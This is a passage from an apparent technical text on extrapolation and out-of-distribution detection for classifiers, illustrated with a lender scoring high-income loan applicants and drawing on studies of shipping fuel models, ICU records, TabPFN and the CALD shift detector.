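An engineering formula can supply the size of an effect, which causal selection does not. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) compared models of annual fuel consumption that contain different amounts of physics. This is a regression problem, with 2,443 annual records for dry bulk carriers and 1,036 for container ships, all for European voyages from 2019 to 2021.

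In the standard formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed. Slowing down by 10% cuts power by 27% and makes the voyage 11% longer, so the main engine burns about 19% less fuel if its efficiency stays the same. The researchers compared this formula with regressions that keep its form but estimate its coefficients, and with machine-learning models that can fit any pattern. They also built hybrids, in which a flexible model corrects the level of a structural model's prediction but does not take speed or anything derived from it as an input, so the hybrid's response to speed comes entirely from the structural model.

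After training on data from 2019 and 2020, every estimated model predicted total fuel consumption in 2021 to within a few percent. The original formula overestimated it by 6.5% for dry bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships. The researchers then changed all speeds at sea by between −20% and +10%. For dry bulk carriers, the machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use, contrary to the formula. As a result, a cost-benefit calculation using these models found that slowing down lost money, whereas it paid for itself according to the formula.

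One flexible model predicted fuel per mile and multiplied that by distance. It handled unseen distances well because its form made fuel proportional to distance, but it did not respond usefully to speed. Like the loan-to-income ratio, it helped with only one kind of change. When the researchers trained on one type of ship and tested on the other, versions of the formula with two adjustable numbers predicted fuel use to within a few percent, whichever type they trained on. The machine-learning models did worst.

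The evidence for the cube law is weaker than this suggests. No ship made the hypothetical speed changes, so the study judged the models by their agreement with the formula. In a test with real outcomes, the researchers withheld the slowest or fastest quarter of the dry bulk records. Models with the fixed speed relation did considerably worse on those records than models that estimated it, but for container ships the fixed relation transferred well.

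Extrapolation alone did not explain the flat response. Kasahara and colleagues removed measurement error by replacing the reported fuel figures with the formula's output, then retrained the models. Linear models, whose features included the formula's result, recovered the speed response exactly. Tree models deviated from it at the edges, but too little to account for the original failure. The altered inputs were also mostly similar to the training data. Even with speeds 20% lower, only 10% of the records were farther from the centre of the flexible models' training data than 95% of the original records were.

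Simulated errors in the engine data, at sizes the researchers considered realistic, didn't explain the failure either. A regression with the engineering form but free coefficients also lost most of the speed response. It fitted an efficiency curve that made fuel per hour nearly proportional to speed rather than to speed cubed. Forcing the curve to be flat at the engine's design load restored the response, although statistical tests rejected this restriction. The researchers can't tell whether the conflict comes from the way ships report fuel or from a real departure from the formula.

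A lender could build a similar hybrid for classification:

log-odds = −b·ln(income) + g(other features).

If g receives neither income nor anything computed from it, doubling income always changes the log-odds by −b·ln 2, which prevents g from adding an upturn at high incomes. But the lender has no physical law to start from, unlike the shipping researchers. It must still justify b and assume that the other features have the same effect on people earning $400,000 as on past borrowers.

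### Must a model match the mechanism?

*Exactness at Inference* makes the much stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input.

To extrapolate correctly, a model must be able to represent the right rule, and the training data must show which rule that is. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can continue the function |x| with essentially no error, because both consist of straight pieces. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it misses the other 47.

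In another experiment, a search for formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 points and was almost exact on distant queries. It returned a wrong formula when sine was not among its permitted operations. A neural network with sine units had a training loss 10 to 100 times lower than a ReLU network's, but its error at unseen distances was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. Even the lower error makes the predictions useless, because the function's values lie between −1 and 1.

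However, this goes too far as a claim about useful accuracy. Under function A, a tree that learned a 5% default rate at the edge of the data would be exactly right at $400,000, although it represents nothing about the savings that keep such borrowers safe. The paper allows a similar exception for functions that level off. One could call the tree equivalent to the true rule because both are flat, but equivalence would then mean only that the two give the same answers, which makes the claim trivial. Classification also tolerates some errors. If the lender's cut-off is 10%, predictions of 3% and 6% lead to the same decision.

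*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which classification can succeed without assuming a particular form for the process that generates the inputs. It divides the hidden causes of an image into a part that determines its class and a part that doesn't, such as the background. Only the second part may leave the training support. If that part affects few enough pixels, a classifier can still recognise a cow against an unfamiliar background, such as the moon. If it can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, the change must be moderate and the classes well separated.

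These conditions help with irrelevant changes, but Kong and colleagues exclude the lender's problem because income affects default and therefore belongs to the part that must stay within the training support.

*Exactness at Inference* requires exact agreement that doesn't degrade even under a shift chosen to defeat the model, so high accuracy on one particular shift would not refute it. A lender doesn't need that much, since a prediction of 5% where the true rate is 6% would serve it well. Partial knowledge can also help. In the shipping study, multiplying the engineering formula by one estimated number removed nearly all of the formula's bias in the 2021 data.

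Even a lender that had found the true mechanism would have trouble proving it. In the sine experiment, the correct formula fitted the training data about thirty orders of magnitude better than its nearest rival, but only because the data contained almost no noise. Loan outcomes are much noisier, so the lender would still need repayment records from people with higher incomes to check any proposed mechanism.

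## Detecting and handling unfamiliar inputs in use

Once the classifier is in use, the lender must decide which predictions to act on before it knows any outcomes. It needs to check each applicant separately and also check recent applicants as a batch. Suppose one applicant in a batch of 500 earns $2 million. She changes the batch's income distribution by only 0.2 percentage points, too little for a batch test to detect, but a range check flags her. If instead the share of applicants earning $100,000 to $150,000 rises from 8% to 30%, each of them passes the range check, and the lender can detect the change only by comparing the batch with past borrowers.

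### Scores for a single applicant

The range check should come first and use the raw values, before any clipping or transformation. It catches gross errors well. If a software fault multiplies incomes by 10, even the lowest income in the lender's records becomes $200,000, so every faulty value is out of range. The same fault in loan amounts is harder to catch, because a $3,000 loan becomes $30,000, which is still in range.

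Mahalanobis distance takes all the features together. It is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ contains the average of each training feature and Σ is the features' covariance matrix. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose past incomes have a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, loan amounts have a mean of $15,000 and a standard deviation of $8,000, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The applicant who earns $22,000 and wants $50,000 then has a distance of 5.9. Without the correlation it would be 4.6, because a large loan on a low income is more unusual when the two normally rise together. The applicant who earns $400,000 and wants $20,000 has a distance of 12.7.

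If both features were normally distributed, 1% of past borrowers would have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03. Real incomes are skewed, so the lender should set its limit from loans it did not use to compute μ and Σ. Any limit on Mahalanobis distance passes every applicant inside an ellipse around the data, even in gaps where there were no past loans. A limit of 3.03 would therefore pass the applicant who earns $24,000 and wants $29,000 (distance 2.97), although the old lending rules excluded every loan like hers.

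The distance to the k-th nearest past borrower doesn't assume any such shape. If the lender measures both features in standard deviations, the tenth-nearest borrower is typically about 0.04 away near the centre of the data. For the applicant who earns $24,000 and wants $29,000, no past borrower can be closer than 0.2, because every past borrower with a loan that large earned at least $30,000. Distances are also long where loans were legitimate but rare, so the local outlier factor method compares the density of past borrowers around the applicant with the density around her neighbours.

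A density model estimates how common inputs like a given input x are and flags the rare ones. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), for example, fits a normal distribution that varies mainly along a few directions. An autoencoder, which can also flag unfamiliar inputs but doesn't estimate a density, is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

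The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's own confidence, usually its highest class probability or the entropy of its prediction. With several classifiers, the lender can also measure their disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. At an income of $2 million, the logistic regression gives a default probability near 0 and the small ReLU network gives one near 1. Their average is 50%, so the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. But disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the classifiers extrapolate differently. Two logistic regressions with slopes of −0.02 and −0.015 would both give a probability near 0, so their mutual information would also be near 0.

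### Confidence scores on corrupted patient records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested such scores on two collections of intensive-care records. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. The classifiers used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, which about 13% did. Each patient had 588 features, derived from 14 measurements such as heart rate and blood pH.

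To simulate faulty data, the researchers chose one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They then computed the AUROC of each uncertainty score, which here is the probability that a corrupted record scores higher than an original one. They repeated this with 100 different features and averaged the results.

For most methods, the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the factor grew, although a useful score should do better as the values become more extreme. These methods included ordinary networks, networks with recalibrated probabilities, most ensembles, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off. The lender's logistic regression shows how this can happen. If a fault turns an income of $60,000 into $600,000, the predicted probability of repayment rises from 90% to 99.9998%, so the corrupted record gets a more confident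 prediction than the real one.

Four methods performed well: PPCA, the autoencoder, an anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop. An anchored ensemble pulls each network towards its own random starting point to keep the networks different. Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution over a network's weights. Its success is of little practical use, because its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network. The researchers suspect that its predictions varied because it had fitted the data poorly.

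Real groups of patients were much harder to detect. Ulmer and colleagues removed groups from the training data, such as emergency admissions, one sex or people with epilepsy, and tested whether the scores would identify them as unfamiliar. Every method, including PPCA and the autoencoder, failed on every group except newborns, who differed from the other patients on the largest share of features. For emergency admissions, detection was barely better than guessing and the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74, so a hospital would have received poor predictions with no warning.

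The scores worked better when the researchers trained on one collection and treated the other as unfamiliar, with PPCA and the autoencoder again performing best. But the classifiers also predicted deaths well on the other collection, so a hospital that rejected the predictions for every flagged patient would have discarded accurate ones.

Ulmer and colleagues attribute the failures to the shape of the classifiers' decision regions, which often extend without limit into areas that contain no data. Averaging several classifiers widens the strip of uncertain predictions where their boundaries differ, but predictions remain confident in most of the area outside the data.

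### What later benchmarks found

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the multiplication test with newer detectors on eICU and on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston records. The next table gives some AUROCs for eICU. The transformer is a network that uses attention to relate features to each other. The Mahalanobis distance uses the ordinary network's internal representation of each patient.

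| Score | Feature × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, ordinary network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Highest class probability, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

Even the best scores stay well below 1, perhaps partly because multiplication leaves zero values unchanged. Density models as a group are not reliably good either, and one designed for mixed data types scored about 0.50 on eICU for all three factors. The transformer avoids the worst failures, but in a two-dimensional example its confidence still rose along some directions away from the data.

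When the researchers treated one hospital collection as familiar and the other as unfamiliar, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.965 when fitted to eICU and 0.998 when fitted to MIMIC-IV. When they split eICU at age 70, no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.52. This may be less serious than it looks, since many patients on either side of 70 have similar measurements. If the lender knows which feature, such as region, defines a missing group, it can check that feature directly without a general detector.

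### New groups that should pass

A detector can also be too sensitive and reject inputs that the classifier can handle. An online marketplace that classifies listings by product category should reject a listing from an unknown category but accept one from a new seller in a known category. Wu and colleagues studied this distinction in tabular models that learn in context. They found that splitting the data at random hides the problem, because the same sellers, patients or machines then appear in both the labelled table and the test data.

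In an experiment on six tasks with TabPFN, the unknown-class rows stayed the same while the acceptable rows came either from familiar groups or from new ones. All eight detectors scored higher with familiar groups, by 5.2 to 15.8 AUROC points on a scale of 0 to 100, and their ranking changed. The largest gap was for Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's internal representation. Random splits test on familiar groups, so a developer who relied on them could choose the wrong detector and overestimate how well it would work.

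Distance scores detect many unknown classes but also flag unfamiliar inputs that are acceptable, while confidence scores often miss unknown classes. On four tables from a larger benchmark, TabPFN's highest class probability had an AUROC below 0.24 for detecting unknown classes, while a nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.84 to 0.87 on three of them. In a dataset of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on familiar people, 0.51 on new people making known gestures, and 0.76 on an unknown gesture. Confidence therefore ranked known gestures made by new people as more unusual than the unknown gesture.

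Context-Calibrated Detection simulates new groups using the labelled data. It removes one group, scores its rows against the remaining groups, and repeats this for every group to estimate what scores to expect from acceptable rows in new groups. It then uses these results to calibrate and weight three distances and the model's confidence. On 14 tables its mean AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour distance tuned to tolerate new groups, but on its worst table its AUROC was 0.488, no better than chance.

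A lender that predicts only two outcomes rarely meets an unknown class, but it can set its distance limits in the same way, by holding out groups of borrowers. If a limit flags 5% of borrowers in a random held-out sample but 30% in a held-out region, a new branch with 1,000 applicants could send about 300 of them to loan officers instead of the planned 50. The method assumes that new groups vary about as much as the old ones. No past group had incomes above $150,000, so holding groups out can't show which applicants above that level are safe to accept.

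### Training a classifier to be less confident far away

Another approach is to change the classifier so that it is less confident on inputs unlike its training data. Outlier exposure adds a large set of unrelated examples to the training data and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. A related method trains an extra class, often called "none", on the unrelated examples. Neither method guarantees low confidence in the ordinary classes far from the training data. In a ReLU network, every class's score eventually changes linearly as an input moves away in a fixed direction, so an ordinary class's score can still exceed that of the extra class.

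Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, make the extra class's score grow faster. Let G(x) be the vector of signals that the network passes to its last layer. An ordinary class c has the score w_c · G(x) + b_c. The extra class has

w · G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each component and every weight in w is positive. When G grows in proportion to distance, ordinary scores grow at most linearly and the extra score grows quadratically. The extra class therefore wins eventually.

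Suppose the lender's scores are 0 for default, 1 + 0.02x for repayment and 0.0002x² − 6 for the extra class, where x is income in thousands of dollars. The extra class has a probability of 0.4% at an income of $150,000, 5% at $200,000, 62% at $250,000 and almost 100% at $400,000. But if the coefficient of x² were ten times smaller, the extra class would not overtake repayment until income reached about $1.27 million, and the classifier would still rate the applicant earning $400,000 as very safe. The theorem holds for both coefficients because it concerns only the limit as income grows.

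A more general theorem in the paper applies to any network, including those in which G stops growing. It guarantees only that the limiting probability of an ordinary class is below 1, so that limit could still be 99.9%.

The researchers tested their method on five image datasets. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar inputs it accepted. On every dataset, the new method accepted 0% of artificial inputs very far from the data, while a standard network accepted about 100% and outlier exposure accepted 57% to 100%. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as the familiar data, the new method accepted 6% of more realistic unfamiliar images, the standard network 51%, and outlier exposure 12%. A density model fitted to the network's internal signals also accepted 0% of the very distant inputs, but 38% of the realistic ones.

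These methods learned from 300,000 random images. The lender has no comparable collection of people who are definitely not suitable applicants. It could generate artificial applicants with incomes from $150,000 to $5 million, but it would then be choosing the boundary itself, and a range check is a simpler way to do that.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a stated probability. The lender takes n past loans that it did not use for training and gives each the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the outcome that occurred. For an error rate α, it uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as a limit q. A new applicant's set contains every outcome with a score of at most q. If the new applicant and the n borrowers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely,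 the set contains her true outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose α is 5% and q is 0.86. The set then includes default when the predicted probability of default is at least 14%. For the applicant on $400,000, the logistic regression gives 0.012%, so her set contains only repayment. The guarantee doesn't apply to this seemingly firm answer, because she doesn't come from the same population as the past borrowers.

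A weighted version allows for covariate shift. It gives each past loan the importance weight w(xᵢ) described earlier, and gives the new applicant a share of

w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

Her own score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If her share of the total weight exceeds α, the limit is also infinite and the set contains both outcomes. With 1,000 past loans of weight 1 and α = 5%, this happens when w(x) is above about 53. At $400,000 the training density is zero and her weight is infinite, so her set always contains both default and repayment, which makes it certain to be right but useless to the lender.

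No method can avoid this without further assumptions. If the default rate at $400,000 could be anything from 0 to 100%, a method that guarantees 95% coverage there must include default at least 95% of the time, in case everybody defaults, and repayment at least 95% of the time, in case nobody does. Each outcome is then left out at most 5% of the time, so the method returns both at least 90% of the time.

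### Two-sample tests on a batch

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 10,000 past borrowers and 500 new applicants, a gap of about 6.2 percentage points is significant at the 95% confidence level. If the lender tests four features and divides the permitted false-positive rate equally among them, the required gap rises to about 7.3 points. If the share of applicants earning over $100,000 rises from 8% to 30%, the gap at that income is 22 points.

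Testing features separately can miss a change in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing similarities between whole records. Its square is

average similarity within the past group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

The result is near zero when the groups are alike. Alternatively, the lender can train a second classifier to tell new applicants from past borrowers. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% on held-out cases means the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. In the example above, the best rule based only on whether income exceeds $100,000 would be 61% accurate.

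All three tests measure changes in the inputs, not whether the predictions have become less accurate. Suppose the default rates in the lender's three income bands stay at 14%, 7% and 3%. If the share of high earners rises to 30% and the other two bands shrink in proportion, the overall default rate falls from 11% to about 9.1%. The accuracy of a rule that predicts repayment for everyone then rises from 89% to about 90.9%, even though each test detects a clear shift.

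### Detecting harmful shift with CALD

A harmful shift is a change in the inputs that lowers the classifier's accuracy by more than a stated tolerance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such shifts for use with in-context tabular models, which it calls prior-fitted networks (PFNs). The test, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), needs no outcomes for the new batch of inputs.

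CALD uses a fixed set of labelled past cases, called the anchor, that are not in the model's labelled table. Only the decoder, the part of the model that turns its internal signals into predictions, changes during the test. The steps are:

1. The program takes a batch of 128 familiar cases and records the model's predicted classes for them.
2. It adjusts the decoder in 50 small steps. Each step tries to lower the prediction error on the anchor and, at the same time, to make the model contradict its recorded predictions on the batch.
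3. It records the final error on the anchor, λ, and restores the original decoder.
4. It repeats this for K = 50 familiar batches, which gives the normal range of λ.
5. It runs the same procedure on a new batch and raises an alarm if λ is lower than all but the lowest 5% of the familiar values.

A low error on the anchor is the warning sign because of how the two aims interact. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor error and g_e the gradient of the disagreement error. For a small step size η, the change in the anchor error is approximately

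−η‖g_a‖² − η(g_a · g_e).

Suppose η is 0.01 and ‖g_a‖² is 1. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the model's predictions on the batch also worsens its predictions on the anchor, so g_a · g_e is negative. When g_a · g_e is −0.8, the anchor error falls by only 0.002. If the model represents the batch differently from the anchor, changing its predictions on the batch barely affects those on the anchor, so g_a · g_e is close to zero. When it is exactly zero, the anchor error falls by 0.010.

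The researchers prove that, under a certain condition, λ is lower on average for sufficiently distant batches. That condition failed on all ten datasets for which they estimated it, so the support for CALD comes from the experiments. On nine of the ten datasets, the average interference was weaker for shifted batches, as the explanation predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 datasets, of which seven were ordinary tables and seven contained numerical representations of images or text. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the largest fall they would attribute to chance with 1,280 cases. The next table shows the percentage of shifted batches that raised an alarm in the seven ordinary datasets, for CALD and for a nearest-neighbour distance.

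| Dataset and shift | Change in accuracy, points | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital readmission: emergency to elective | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit default: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Census income: between US states | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 77% |
| Bank marketing: before and after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
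| Heart disease: Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 99% |
| Forest cover: low to high altitude | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last two shifts count as harmful, so an ideal detector would raise no alarm on the first five. On Adult Income, accuracy was 82% for men and 91% for women, probably because fewer of the women had high incomes. Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, MMD, a classifier trained to separate the groups, and the model's highest class probability all raised an alarm every time. A relative version of Mahalanobis distance raised no alarm 69% of the time.

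CALD raised no alarm on Adult Income, possibly because λ rose rather than because the method identified the shift as harmless. CALD raises an alarm only when λ is low, so a rise would not trigger one. A rise could also explain the paper's AUROC of 1.000 for λ on this dataset, which means that λ separated the two groups perfectly.

CALD also raises many other false alarms. Averaged over the seven harmless shifts, including those in images and text, it raised an alarm on 53% of batches with TabPFN and 43% with TabICL. On the seven harmful shifts, it raised an alarm on 77% of batches with TabPFN and 95% with TabICL. With TabICL, an alarm based on the highest class probability also caught 95% of harmful batches but raised false alarms on 55% of harmless ones, so CALD was modestly better. With TabPFN, an existing score called GradOrth caught about as many harmful batches as CALD and raised fewer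 false alarms (36%). A confidence score may not work as well with the lender's logistic regression, whose confidence rises with income.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when the true outcomes aren't known. A change in the inputs lowers accuracy only if it brings more cases of the kind the classifier gets wrong, and the features alone don't show which cases those are. The researchers suggest raising the alarm only if the classifier's average confidence on the batch has also fallen. This helps only if its confidence is still reliable on unfamiliar inputs. With the logistic regression, a batch of applicants earning $400,000 would raise the average confidence and suppress the alarm.

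CALD does have a limit on false alarms when nothing has changed. If the familiar and new batches are exchangeable and the settings are fixed in advance, the probability of an alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1),

which is about 7% for α = 0.05 and K = 50. A lender with 5,000 applicants a year would fill 39 batches and could expect at most about three false alarms a year from this source. The 100% alarm rate on bank marketing doesn't contradict the limit, because that batch came from a different distribution.

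However, the limit doesn't cover the results in the table. The researchers chose the step size for each dataset and model using both familiar batches and batches they knew were shifted. A lender couldn't do this before a shift occurs, and choosing a setting after seeing the data breaks the assumption behind the proof. The researchers report that one fixed step size gave similar average detection, with false alarms close to the theoretical limit when nothing had changed. The lender should therefore fix the step size in advance.

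CALD also can't detect a relation shift if the mix of applicants stays the same, so the lender must keep comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, perhaps using missed first payments as an early sign. After a batch alarm, the lender should find which features have changed, look for faults in its software, and examine the first outcomes from the affected applicants before relying on the classifier for them again.

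### What to do with a flagged applicant

Suppose the applicant with a recorded income of $2 million asks to borrow $20,000. The lender would earn $2,000 in interest if she repaid and lose $10,000 if she defaulted, so lending is profitable on average if her default probability is below 16.7%. The lender can't tell whether that probability is 5%, as under function A, or 60%, as under function B. Her income might also be $20,000, recorded in cents, in which case the logistic regression gives a default probability of 19.8%. The table shows the lender's expected profit under three automatic responses.

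| Response | Risk of 5% | Risk of 60% | Recording error, risk of 19.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip income to $150,000 and lend $20,000 | $1,400 | −$5,200 | −$376 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use a simpler rule and lend at most $5,000 | $350 | −$1,300 | −$94 |

Clipping gives a default probability of 1.8% in every case, so the lender approves the loan without staff involvement or delay. If the assumption is wrong, the lender loses money and the borrower has a debt she can't repay. Clipping is reasonable when the lender has reason to believe that risk levels off or keeps falling and has already confirmed the income. The lender should also record that the prediction is for $150,000, or a later reviewer may take 1.8% as evidence about people who earn $2 million.

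Refusing the applicant protects the lender from a loss, but it harms her if she would have repaid. The zeros in the table leave out this harm and the interest that the lender gives up. If the lender refuses all such applicants, it will also never have records of whether they repay.

The simpler rule in the table caps the loan at $5,000 for anyone whose income is outside the training range, without using the classifier. This cuts both the possible loss and the possible profit by three quarters. The applicant is also worse off, because she gets less than she asked for. The rule still extrapolates, but it does so explicitly and limits the damage from a mistake.

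Unlike these rules, a loan officer can collect new information. Under the statement of intended inputs, anyone with an income above $500,000 goes to a loan officer. Suppose the review costs $100. If it reveals the recording error, the lender can correct the income and let the classifier score the applicant normally. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender would then refuse the loan and lose only the $100. If the income is real, the officer has no records of similar borrowers either, but she can ask for tax returns and look at savings and other debts. The lender should not show the officer the logistic regression's estimate of about 10^-18, which could make the loan look safe before she has seen any evidence.

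A review also burdens the applicant, who waits longer and has to supply more documents. The lender should set its limits so that officers have time to examine each case properly, and it should record every flag, decision and later outcome. For the applicants it approves, it can then use those records to check whether the flags identify risky people or only unusual ones.
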